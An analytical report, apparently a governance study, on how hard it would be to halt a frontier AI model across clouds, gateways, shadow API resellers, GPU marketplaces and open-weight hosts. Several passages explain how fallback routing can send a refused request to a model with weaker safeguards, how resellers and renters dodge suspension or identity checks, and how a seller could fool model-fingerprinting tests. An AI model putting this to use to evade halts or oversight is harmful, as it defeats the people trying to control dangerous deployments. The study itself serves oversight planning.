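When GitHub announced that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would leave Copilot on September 1, 2026, it made an exception for individual subscribers on annual plans, who had paid in advance, so that they would still have a Sonnet model. Amazon promised to keep models launched before September 7, 2026 on Bedrock for at least 12 months. It also lets the developer raise the price during the last months of the notice period, which gives customers a reason to leave early and pays for the chips used by those who stay.

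Reserved capacity creates a similar obligation. Amazon sells no new reservations for a model in its notice period but lets customers keep using existing ones. On Azure, Microsoft upgrades shared deployments automatically, but customers with reserved capacity have to move themselves. They can test the replacement in their own regions only from about 30 days before the old model retires. The move takes 20 to 30 minutes, without downtime, if they let Azure shift the traffic, so nearly all the waiting is for testing and planning.

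Fine-tuned versions take longer to replace, because the customer has to train a new model on its data and check the results again. OpenAI retires them on the same day as the base model, while Microsoft lets many run for another year. In February, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. The end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o was then March 31, 2027, and by June Microsoft had moved it to October 1. Microsoft tells customers they cannot get a retirement date extended, but it evidently extends some dates on its own initiative.

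Even customers without special contracts may have trouble finding a substitute, because a newer model might be better at most tasks and still fail at the one a company's product depends on. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare answers, speed and cost before switching. In thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a genuine behavioral replacement", and another fears that retiring an image model will break a game's visual identity. These users have a reason to object, and forum titles can't show how common the problem is.

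Model names also cause confusion. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* announced a large batch of shutdowns for 2026. A developer pointed out in a reply that the list included "gpt-4-turbo", an alias that directs requests to a particular dated version, but not the dated version itself. The developer also found that a model listed for shutdown in October had already been removed in March. OpenAI has time to correct such mistakes when it gives months of notice, but during an emergency halt, an ambiguous list could lead an operator to disable the alias and leave the version behind it running.

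### Keeping the weights

Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of retired models is the clearest commitment of its kind. The company retires models to free capacity for new ones but acknowledges that this has drawbacks for users who value a particular model and for researchers who want to compare old models with new ones.

As part of the same policy, Anthropic interviews models before it retires them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for people going through a model's retirement.

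OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no comparable promise, though the company must keep some retired weights for a time. It may sell developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its public shutdown. Bedrock customers can likewise arrange privately with a model's developer for access after the end date. A retired model may therefore still run for a few customers while everyone else's requests fail. Anyone checking a safety halt would need to ask about these arrangements, because test requests to the public endpoint wouldn't detect them.

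A developer that has kept a retired model's weights can restore it, which makes it easier to give in when customers protest, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. Restoring GPT-4o did little harm if OpenAI had retired it only to move people to GPT-5. If OpenAI had withdrawn it as dangerous, the same protests would have put pressure on the company to bring back a dangerous model.

Some users want developers to go further. In a thread active on OpenAI's forum in September 2026, they asked the company to publish the weights of Sora 2, its video model, before shutting it down. Anyone with suitable chips could then have kept Sora 2 running, and OpenAI could not have stopped it.

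### Stopping an old model quickly

A six-month retirement schedule is poor evidence that a model needs six months to stop. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day and removed the model from ChatGPT a few months later without notice. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to shorten the schedule when there is a safety, security or compliance problem. But none of these examples involved stopping a long-established model on every cloud at once, so how long that would take is still uncertain. The engineering would probably take hours or a day, as long as every host had a correct list of versions and agreed to act.

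The disruption is harder to estimate. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a closer comparison than Fable 5. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year, and OpenAI offered a newer model in its place, yet the company reversed the removal within days. Even this example may understate the disruption to businesses, since a person who dislikes GPT-5 can still type a question into it, while a program built around GPT-4o may stop working. But OpenAI would have had a much better reason to stand by its decision if GPT-4o had been dangerous or a government had ordered its removal.

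Automatic upgrades like Microsoft's could reduce the disruption of halting a model. Microsoft moved Standard customers from the two oldest versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available on that service. It added GPT-5.1 in all eight regions that had served the old versions, so customers' deployments could continue without interruption. Customers who had turned off automatic upgrades would have lost service on the retirement date. In an emergency, an operator could likewise send requests to a safer model as it stopped the dangerous one.

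But it would need a suitable replacement ready. Microsoft usually chooses one only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because it expects better models to appear in the meantime. A model on Azure therefore has no official successor for more than a year of its typical 18-month life. If Microsoft had to stop the model during that time, it would have to choose a substitute the same day, and customers would be testing that substitute on live work.

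## Resellers and gateways: OpenRouter and unofficial access

Some customers choose a substitute long before a model stops, because they buy models through a gateway. A gateway is a single address where a reseller such as OpenRouter offers models from many developers. The customer has one account and one bill, and names a model in each request.

When OpenRouter (2026) announced in August that it was joining the payments company Stripe, it had 90 employees and was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. It advertises more than 500 models and over 80 providers, the companies that run the models.

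### How a gateway picks a host

When several companies run the same model, the gateway chooses one for each request. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default choice depends on each host's measured price, speed, delay and reliability. Hosts with an outage in the last 30 seconds are tried last. Among the rest, a host's chance of being tried first is inversely proportional to the square of its price. In OpenRouter's example, host A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has just had an outage. A and C have weights of 1 and 1/9, so A is tried first for nine of every ten requests and C for the tenth. B is tried only if both A and C fail.

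Suppose B recovers and A then halts the model because it is dangerous. The gateway now tries A last and divides the traffic between B and C by their weights, 1/4 and 1/9, so B gets about 69% and C 31%. Customers can still use the model, at two or three times the price, unless they have told the gateway to use only host A.

The number of hosts depends mainly on whether the weights are public. On November 10, the day after the release of Anthropic's closed-weight Fable 5.2, the price-comparison site ModelIndex showed five listings for it in *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Two were Anthropic's, at different prices, and the others were Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. As with Opus 5, only three parties would have to act to halt the model. For open-weight models, the site listed 26 providers in *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and 29 in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing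 & Speed* (2026). Some of those may also be double entries, but that could not explain such a large difference.

Companies take time to start hosting an open-weight model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) listed DeepSeek as the only host when that model came out on October 17, although the weights were already public. ModelIndex counted 29 providers for the older V4 Flash ten weeks after its release. A halt in a model's first days would probably have to reach far fewer companies than a later one, although the two lists aren't strictly comparable because OpenRouter includes only hosts it deals with.

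### More customers, no more copies

Another gateway, ngrok, added Fable 5.2 the day after its release. According to ngrok's *Claude Fable 5.2 is in AI Gateway* (2026), customers can pay with ngrok credits or use their own Anthropic key, the code that identifies an account. If Anthropic stopped the model, requests would fail either way. Anthropic could warn customers who use their own key, since it has their accounts on file, but it may know nothing about those who use ngrok credits, so ngrok would have to warn them.

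Resale therefore increases the number of people to notify, but not the number who must act. *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing & Performance*, from the reseller directory LMSpeed, counted 59 sellers of Fable 5 that June, at prices from $0.411 to $547.50 per million input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the next version, Fable 5.1, at $10, so some of these listings were probably errors or sold something other than the real model. But even if all 59 sellers were genuine, they were forwarding requests to the same few operators and would all have lost the model on June 12.

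A gateway can also help with a halt by removing a model from its list. In the week to August 2, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 7.22 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). That was roughly a tenth of the gateway's traffic. OpenRouter could have cut off everyone using the model through its service with one decision, without contacting the hosts. But the hosts would still have had their copies, and customers could have gone to them directly.

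### When another model takes over the work

Gateways can also switch a failed request to a different model. With OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the customer lists models in order of preference, and OpenRouter tries the next one if the first returns an error. By default, any error triggers the switch, including an overlong prompt, a moderation flag, a rate limit or downtime. The customer pays the price of whichever model answered. The response includes that model's name, but an application may not check it.

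The replacement model can be very different from the original. OpenRouter's example falls back from the latest Claude Sonnet to MythoMax, an open-weight model from another developer that has only 13 billion parameters. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, from the manual for the LiteLLM gateway, describes a similar switch after a set number of failed retries. Its example moves from one OpenAI model to another.

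This matters most for agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task. Suppose an agent is halfway through rewriting a company's billing software when every copy of Fable 5 stops. The files, the instructions and the record of earlier steps are on the company's computers, and the agent's program sends what the model needs with each request. When the next request to Fable 5 fails, the gateway sends it to Opus 4.8, which continues the work from the same point.

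If the problem was a flaw in Fable 5, this is close to ideal. It also makes a halt easier to order, because fewer customers lose service. But if the agent was running a fraud, it continues on Opus 4.8 unless that model refuses. To end the fraud, someone would have to stop the agent or close its owner's account at the gateway.

A model that started behaving dangerously partway through a task would be harder to deal with. It may have written a harmful plan into the record, which the replacement would receive as part of its instructions. A well-behaved replacement might refuse to continue, but a refusal can also cause the gateway to try the next model on the list.

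Vercel recommends fallback models for refused requests. When Fable 5 returned with stricter classifiers, Zheng suggested listing Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as backups. Both are Anthropic models with safeguards, so this is a sensible way to handle harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake. But a customer who lists a model with weak safeguards could use the same feature to get an answer that Fable 5 rightly refused to give.

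An operator could send a special error meaning that the whole job should stop. With OpenRouter's default settings, even that error could trigger a fallback, so gateways would first have to agree to treat it differently.

### Unofficial resale

OpenRouter and ngrok sell access openly, but many smaller sellers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. Shadow APIs sell access to closed-weight models through their own accounts or credits, don't disclose where requests go, and serve countries where the developer doesn't sell. OpenRouter falls outside this definition because it discloses its routing.

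Customers use shadow APIs because official access is expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable where they live. OpenAI's service, for example, isn't directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic forbids sales in unsupported regions, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its service from such places.

Suspension works only if the developer can recognize the account. The developer has the seller's account on file, and that account may carry requests from hundreds of strangers. A seller with many accounts under false names would lose only a small part of its supply each time the developer closed one. Spreading requests across accounts also makes misuse harder to notice. According to Zheng, Anthropic retains Fable 5's prompts and answers because some patterns of misuse are visible only across many requests. If one person's requests pass through twenty accounts,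 each account contains only part of the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far shadow APIs had spread among researchers. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until it found no new services. It found 17 services in total, which appeared in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. These figures cover only researchers who share their code, so they can't be used to estimate how much of a developer's traffic comes from unofficial sellers.

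Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the team wrote its paper. A regulator who wanted to order these sellers to cut off certain customers would often not know whom to address.

### Whether the model is genuine

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether customers get the model they pay for. They requested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each of three popular services. For each of the 24 combinations, they sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of answers from known models. This test is called fingerprinting because models differ in their typical wording and choices.

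Eleven of the 24 failed, meaning their answers looked more like a different model's. Three more matched the right model poorly. In a check on six endpoints the team had set up itself, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, the eleven failures would include fewer than one false alarm on average.

Not all eleven look like fraud. Two requests for GPT-5 apparently went to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and that kind of substitution saves a seller money. But in four other cases the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Careless routing may explain those four better than cheating.

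A shadow API can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs, all of which had passed the test. The similar scores might mean the shadow APIs shared a supplier or a faulty setting, but the team could not establish the cause.

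These results are useful for checking a halt. If a shadow API still advertises a model a week after its developer says it has stopped every copy, that is weak evidence that a copy survived. The seller may be passing off another model under the old name, so an inspector would have to test the model being served.

Such tests have become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can identify them. The test compares a seller's pattern with one from a trusted source and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. The team tried it on 16 models, substituting each for every other, which made 240 pairs. The test detected most of the substitutions with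 250 requests per test, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

After a full halt, an inspector would have no trusted copy of the model to compare with. Miao and colleagues store reference patterns and reuse them, so the inspector could still run the test if someone had recorded the model's pattern before the halt. Developers could record the pattern of every model at release for a few cents.

A match on this test would be a good reason to look for a running copy, but a mismatch would not prove that none existed. Changing a model's standing instructions or settings can alter its choices enough to make a genuine copy look like a substitute. A seller with a surviving copy could also recognize the test questions and send only those to another model.

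### Blocking some users, or stopping every copy

Unofficial resale is a serious problem for a halt aimed at particular people or countries. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the June 2026 order was this kind of halt.

If Anthropic had blocked only foreign nationals, an unofficial seller with an account in an American's name could have kept selling access to customers in Moscow or Shanghai. Anthropic would have had to find that account among its real American customers, and then find the next one the seller opened. Each seller it missed could have served many people the order was supposed to exclude.

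Anthropic disabled the model for everyone, so it didn't need to find the sellers. Their requests failed no matter whose names were on the accounts. Anything they sold as Fable 5 after that had to be a different model.

The problem could have returned two weeks later, when the government let about 100 approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, because an employee at any of them could have passed answers to an outsider. But about 100 organizations are much easier to watch than millions of accounts.

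Even a full halt would not stop a seller who had obtained a copy of the weights and had chips to run it on.

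## Rented chips: from CoreWeave to GPU marketplaces

Anyone who has a model's weights can rent chips to run it. Anthropic rents hundreds of thousands under multi-year contracts, while a hobbyist can rent eight for an afternoon. Both are operators, so both can stop the copies they run. The owner of the chips matters when a renter refuses to stop, or when nobody knows who the renter is.

### CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic

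CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had 43 active data centers, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The Energy Mag puts CoreWeave's active power at 1.5 gigawatts in mid-2026 and its contracted power at about 3.7 gigawatts.

In March 2025, OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to a CoreWeave filing reproduced in *Wiki/Primary documents*. CoreWeave told investors that another deal later that year, for up to $6.5 billion, brought OpenAI's total commitments to about $22.4 billion. These two deals add up to at most $18.4 billion, so the companies must also have agreed on about $4 billion of other work.

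Anthropic followed in April 2026 with a multi-year agreement that CoreWeave (2026) said would support the "development and deployment" of Claude, which covers both training and serving. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic will get several types of Nvidia chip in US data centers. The companies kept the exact financial terms private.

Under this kind of lease, the neocloud normally supplies working servers, and the developer's engineers load the weights and run the serving software. OpenAI could therefore stop a model on CoreWeave's servers without CoreWeave's help, just as Anthropic could stop a training run at New Carlisle without Amazon's help.

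Subletting can make a model harder to shut down. Microsoft is also a large CoreWeave customer, and it runs its own copies of OpenAI's models. If Microsoft put some of those copies on CoreWeave's chips, Microsoft would be the operator, and CoreWeave might not know whose model was running. If a government then asked CoreWeave to switch off "OpenAI's servers", those copies could keep running.

CoreWeave also has strong financial reasons not to cut off a big customer. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $24.9 billion of debt at the end of March. In the third quarter, the company had net interest expense of $846 million and revenue of $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It has warned investors that a few customers provide much of its revenue. A company in that position would probably want a government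 order before it cut off OpenAI.

### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two big data centers in Memphis. The site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI estimates its computing power at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80 times a year, so it needed chips that already worked.

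SpaceX could spare the site partly because it was awkward for training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. These problems matter much less for inference, as Tom's Hardware explains, so the site suited Anthropic well enough. Inspectors looking for copies of a finished model therefore have more buildings to check than those looking for a frontier training run.

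The lease soon grew to include part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its own Grok 5, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies gave investors.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
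| Total price | $43.75–46.25 billion, by Cape Fear's calculation | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side may first give notice | After three months | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Either company could therefore end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. In November, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) covered a report that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that his company would gladly take the chips back but he expected the opposite. Less than two weeks later, he said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

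Ninety days' notice is too long in an emergency. Musk has claimed that SpaceX can act faster, writing on X that it "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) calls this a kill-switch clause but notes that the press release didn't include it, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract does. Such a clause would let SpaceX lawfully act as a second check on Anthropic. SpaceX could still disconnect the machines without one, but Anthropic might sue for breach of contract.

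SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so it would not be an impartial judge of when Claude is harming humanity. It has a financial reason to keep Anthropic, which is reportedly the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But SpaceX told regulators it could easily rent the chips to others or use them itself, which makes it freer than CoreWeave to drop a customer.

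Switching off Colossus 1 would not halt Claude. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across its cloud providers. If one site shut down, Anthropic could shift the most important work to the others. Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents would have been about a fifth of Anthropic's capacity if the company had added nothing else since the end of 2025. It had added more, so the actual share was smaller.

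Anthropic is also arranging to lease data centers that outside partners will manage, partly to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. It will owe $125.2 billion in rent on those leases over five years. The leases give Anthropic more landlords, any of whom could switch off part of Claude, but no new operators.

### What a landlord can see

A landlord meters the building's power and can measure how much data enters and leaves, which is often enough to distinguish training from serving. Thousands of chips in a synchronous training run pause and resume together, so their power use swings, while the load from customers' requests rises and falls with the working day. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its big cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for chips.

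None of this identifies the model. The same servers may run Opus in the morning and Fable in the afternoon with little change in the meter readings. A provider with physical access to the machines might be able to read the weights, but recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data while they process it. This encryption protects a developer from a dishonest provider, but it would hide a stolen model equally well.

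Without the tenant's help, a landlord could stop one model only by disconnecting everything. At Colossus 1, that would interrupt every Claude model there, including those customers would need as substitutes.

### Renting a few chips from a stranger

GPU marketplaces rent out chips in much smaller quantities. The owners who list machines on Vast.ai range from people with a few gaming cards to professional data centers, and they set their own prices. A renter searches by chip type, memory, price and reliability, then picks a machine and chooses a software package to run on it. The machine is usually ready within minutes. RunPod has offered a choice between servers in established data centers and cheaper ones from individual owners it has vetted.

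Akash, a decentralized network, works by auction. The renter posts a description of the machine they need, owners bid for the job, and a blockchain records the lease. No central company has to approve the lease.

Identity checks for renters are light. An email address and a way to pay are generally enough to start on a marketplace. Vast.ai accepts cryptocurrency as well as cards, and Akash lets renters pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Marketplaces often know more about machine owners than about renters, because they have to pay the owners and want to be sure the machines work.

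Rentals can last minutes or months. Ordinary ones have no fixed term, and the renter pays only for the time used. Interruptible rentals are cheaper but end or pause when someone else offers more. Owners can also set a date after which the machine is unavailable. Someone running a model on these machines has to expect to move it occasionally and will probably keep a copy of the weights elsewhere.

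The big marketplaces advertise thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs, ranging from gaming cards to chips that cost more than a car. Their listings change constantly as people rent and return machines. A marketplace with 10,000 GPUs, each as fast as an H100, would have 0.2% as much computing power as Google, which Epoch AI estimates owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025. The real figure would be smaller because some of the marketplace's GPUs are gaming cards.

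A marketplace therefore can't replace a hyperscaler for serving hundreds of millions of people, but anyone planning a halt needs to know how much a few thousand chips can do.

### The cost of running one copy

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good test case because it is among the larger open-weight models. Its file is about 893 gigabytes, and each GPU must hold its share of the weights in its own fast memory. The server also needs spare memory for the text of each conversation it handles.

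| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that hold the weights | Practical arrangement | Memory left for conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 24 GB | 38 | None on ordinary rented machines | – |
| H100 | 80 GB | 12 | 16 chips in two linked servers | 387 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7 | 8 chips in one server | 235 GB |
| B200 | 180 GB | 5 | 8 chips in one server | 547 GB |

The gaming cards would not work because the chips have to exchange data for every word the model writes. Thirty-eight cards in different people's homes would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. A single server with eight H200s avoids this delay, so it is a convenient unit for estimating the cost.

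Rental prices vary a lot. According to Epoch AI, one-year rentals of an H100 were in the low $2 range per hour in 2024, and prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic's original lease from SpaceX cost more, at $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.27 per GPU per hour. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

At $2.50 to $5.25 per chip, a server with eight H200s costs $20 to $42 an hour, $480 to about $1,000 a day, or $15,000 to $31,000 a month. The lower figures are probably too low, since an H200 usually costs more than an H100. When the server is handling 512 requests at once, the standard limit, each request costs 4 to 8 cents an hour. A small criminal group could afford such a server, and many individuals could afford one for a day or two.

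Suppose a modest marketplace lists 10,000 GPUs, and a fifth of them are in eight-chip servers with at least as much memory as an H200 server. Those 2,000 chips could hold 250 copies of the model and handle 128,000 requests at once. Renting all of them would cost between $5,000 and $10,500 an hour, and prices would rise as the supply ran out. The marketplace would surely notice a customer of that size, but one who rented enough chips for five copies might look like any other small business.

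If the renter ran all 250 copies and agreed to stop, the renter alone could stop them all. If the renter refused, the marketplace alone could do it by closing the account and ending every rental. The halt becomes much harder if the renter spreads the copies over several marketplaces under different names. Without the marketplace's help, or on a decentralized network, an authority might have to contact up to 250 owners, many of whom would not know that their machine was running a language model.

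### How many neoclouds there are

In *ClusterMAX 2.0* (2025), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis rated 84 companies that rent out GPUs and counted 209 in the wider market. Both numbers include hyperscalers. The number of neoclouds could be anywhere from a few dozen to nearly two hundred, depending on how small a company can be and whether marketplaces count.

CoreWeave had an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips provided about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. With the same mix, CoreWeave's 1.5 gigawatts would have supported about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of working chips, about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, to roughly triple in a year, which gives about 28 million by mid-2026. CoreWeave's power figure may include cooling,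 which would lower the estimate, while newer chips would raise it.

There are no comparable figures for the other neoclouds. If together they had between half and twice CoreWeave's capacity, all neoclouds, including CoreWeave, would have had roughly 8 to 15% of the world's capacity.

The definition of a neocloud can change that range as much as the data can. SpaceX now rents out a great deal of capacity, and 凤凰网 reports that it had about 1.7 gigawatts in September, more than CoreWeave had in June. Counting SpaceX as a neocloud would add several percentage points. Oracle, a much older company, also rents whole sites to AI developers. When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave, an analyst may list them under CoreWeave as the owner or Microsoft as the user. For a halt, listing them under the operator would be more useful.

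A government could telephone the ten biggest neoclouds in a morning, and those companies hold most of the neoclouds' capacity. The many small companies add little capacity, but a copy of the model could run on just one of them.

### Asking customers who they are

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. These companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. One advantage over controlling chip sales is that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can't easily take back a chip once it's sold.

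*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers also check some of what customers do with the chips and act against those who break the rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

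These proposals and their thresholds are designed mainly for training. The revoked order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for one training run. An H100 or H200 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a server with eight of them would need about 200 years to reach it. The order also covered clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 50,000 H100s. Someone running a stolen frontier model on eight chips would be far below both thresholds.

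One reply is to check every customer's identity and use thresholds only to decide which rentals to report. Banks ask new customers for identification even when the deposit is small. Universal checks would let a marketplace connect several small rentals by the same person, and would give investigators a name once they found a suspicious server. They would also burden students who want to rent a gaming card for an evening, and create a large store of personal data at companies with little experience of protecting it.

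A narrower rule could apply to any rental with enough memory for a large model, say 800 gigabytes or more across linked machines. That would cover the H200 server and leave out nearly all hobbyists. Renters could get under the limit by compressing the weights, though this usually lowers quality, and smaller models would never reach it. The limit would need regular revision, but it would at least be based on memory, which a running copy needs.

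Large deployments are easier to detect. Heron's 2,000 copies would use 16,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at full speed. A reporting threshold based on a customer's total use, training and inference combined, would cover a deployment of that size. It would also cover many ordinary businesses, so a report could only justify asking questions.

A provider can know a customer's name without knowing which model the customer is running. It may see an 893-gigabyte download followed by weeks of steady use, but a company lawfully running DeepSeek-V4-Pro would produce the same record. To find a stolen model, the provider would have to inspect files or send test questions to a server that the customer has probably locked. Heavy inspection would drive away customers with confidential data, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

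Some renters would also evade identification by using a shell company or a borrowed name, as some sellers of shadow APIs presumably do, or by renting from a provider in a country without the rule. But each workaround takes time and money, and a marketplace that keeps good records can cut off a known renter in minutes. Identification is therefore worth having for a halt even if it misses some people, as long as nobody relies on it to find every copy.

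It also works only while the operator is renting. A server with eight H200s costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and someone who buys one has no rental provider to check their identity or cut the power, although they still depend on an electricity company.

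## Open-weight models: DeepSeek and Kimi on anyone's servers

For twelve days in the fall of 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI could have halted its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own. Moonshot opened the model to paying customers on October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the first day, *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) classed the model as proprietary and listed two ways to buy access, both Moonshot's own. Moonshot then published the weights as promised on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Since then, Moonshot has been able to stop only the copies it runs itself.

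### How quickly other hosts appear

On November 10, Microsoft (2026) announced that Foundry customers could use K3.1 Pro through Fireworks, a company that specializes in serving open-weight models. Foundry was the first big storefront to offer the model, six days after its release. Fireworks supplies the inference infrastructure and Microsoft handles deployment and governance, so Fireworks is probably the operator, though Microsoft could close its customers' access. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, and both have 2.8 trillion weights, so companies that already hosted K3 could presumably run it on much the same setup.

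K3's weights came out in late July, so it gives a better idea of how many hosts K3.1 Pro may end up with, though sources disagree on K3's count. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* had 26 listings in early October, but some companies may be listed twice. *Kimi K3* (2026), published by DeepInfra, itself a host, reports more than 15 hosts on OpenRouter. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 11 in late October, including Amazon Bedrock, Databricks and Together AI. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis covered nine, without Together AI or Fireworks, and it never covered DeepInfra. Relace, InferenceNet, Wafer and Decart appear only among the 26 listings. Together these sources name at least 16 companies.

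An authority planning a halt would have to compile such a list itself and keep it up to date. Even a complete list of sellers would leave out a bank or university that runs K3 on its own servers for its staff.

A customer whose host stopped serving K3 would also lose little by moving to any host still serving it, and a gateway could make the switch automatically. Artificial Analysis puts the same test questions to each host's copy of K3 and compares the results with those of a reference copy. The 11 hosts scored between 95% and 101% of the reference.

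DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 followed a similar path. OpenRouter at first offered it only from DeepSeek itself. On November 16, a month after the model's release, Google Cloud began offering it in preview as a fully managed service, which means Google runs those copies. The same weights can therefore run on the servers of one of the world's largest companies and on those of a little-known start-up. Google has lawyers, a public reputation and a government it must answer to, and would probably stop within hours of a valid order. The start-up might be just as willing to stop, but whoever issued the order would first have to know that it exists.

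No developer can retire an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis now marks K3 as deprecated, but this only means that it recommends K3.1 Pro and tests K3 every 18 hours instead of every six. A host that still has customers for K3 can keep running it for years.

### Downloads, duplicates and derived versions

Download counts are much larger than host counts but easy to misread. KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reports over 400,000 downloads of Kimi K2 in a month, and more than 15,000 a day for each of two DeepSeek models. By spring 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page on Hugging Face showed 5.35 million beside a later release, apparently also a download count.

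That figure can't mean 5.35 million complete copies were downloaded in a short period. K2.5 has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up about 550 gigabytes at four bits each, so that many copies would total nearly three million terabytes. Hugging Face counts requests for certain small files, and a server may make one each time it starts. The number of people who hold a full, working copy is unknown, but it is probably a tiny fraction of the count.

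The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes, which take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. They don't fit in the memory of a server with eight H200s, or even eight B200s, so an operator would normally link two servers, which a small company can still afford to rent.

Third parties release compressed versions of K3, such as qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, which store each weight in fewer bits. One of qtum's versions uses a format that averages roughly 1.6 bits per weight, which would shrink the file to about 550 gigabytes, small enough for one eight-chip server. Compression that severe greatly reduces the model's quality, but an order that named only Moonshot's original file would not cover the compressed version.

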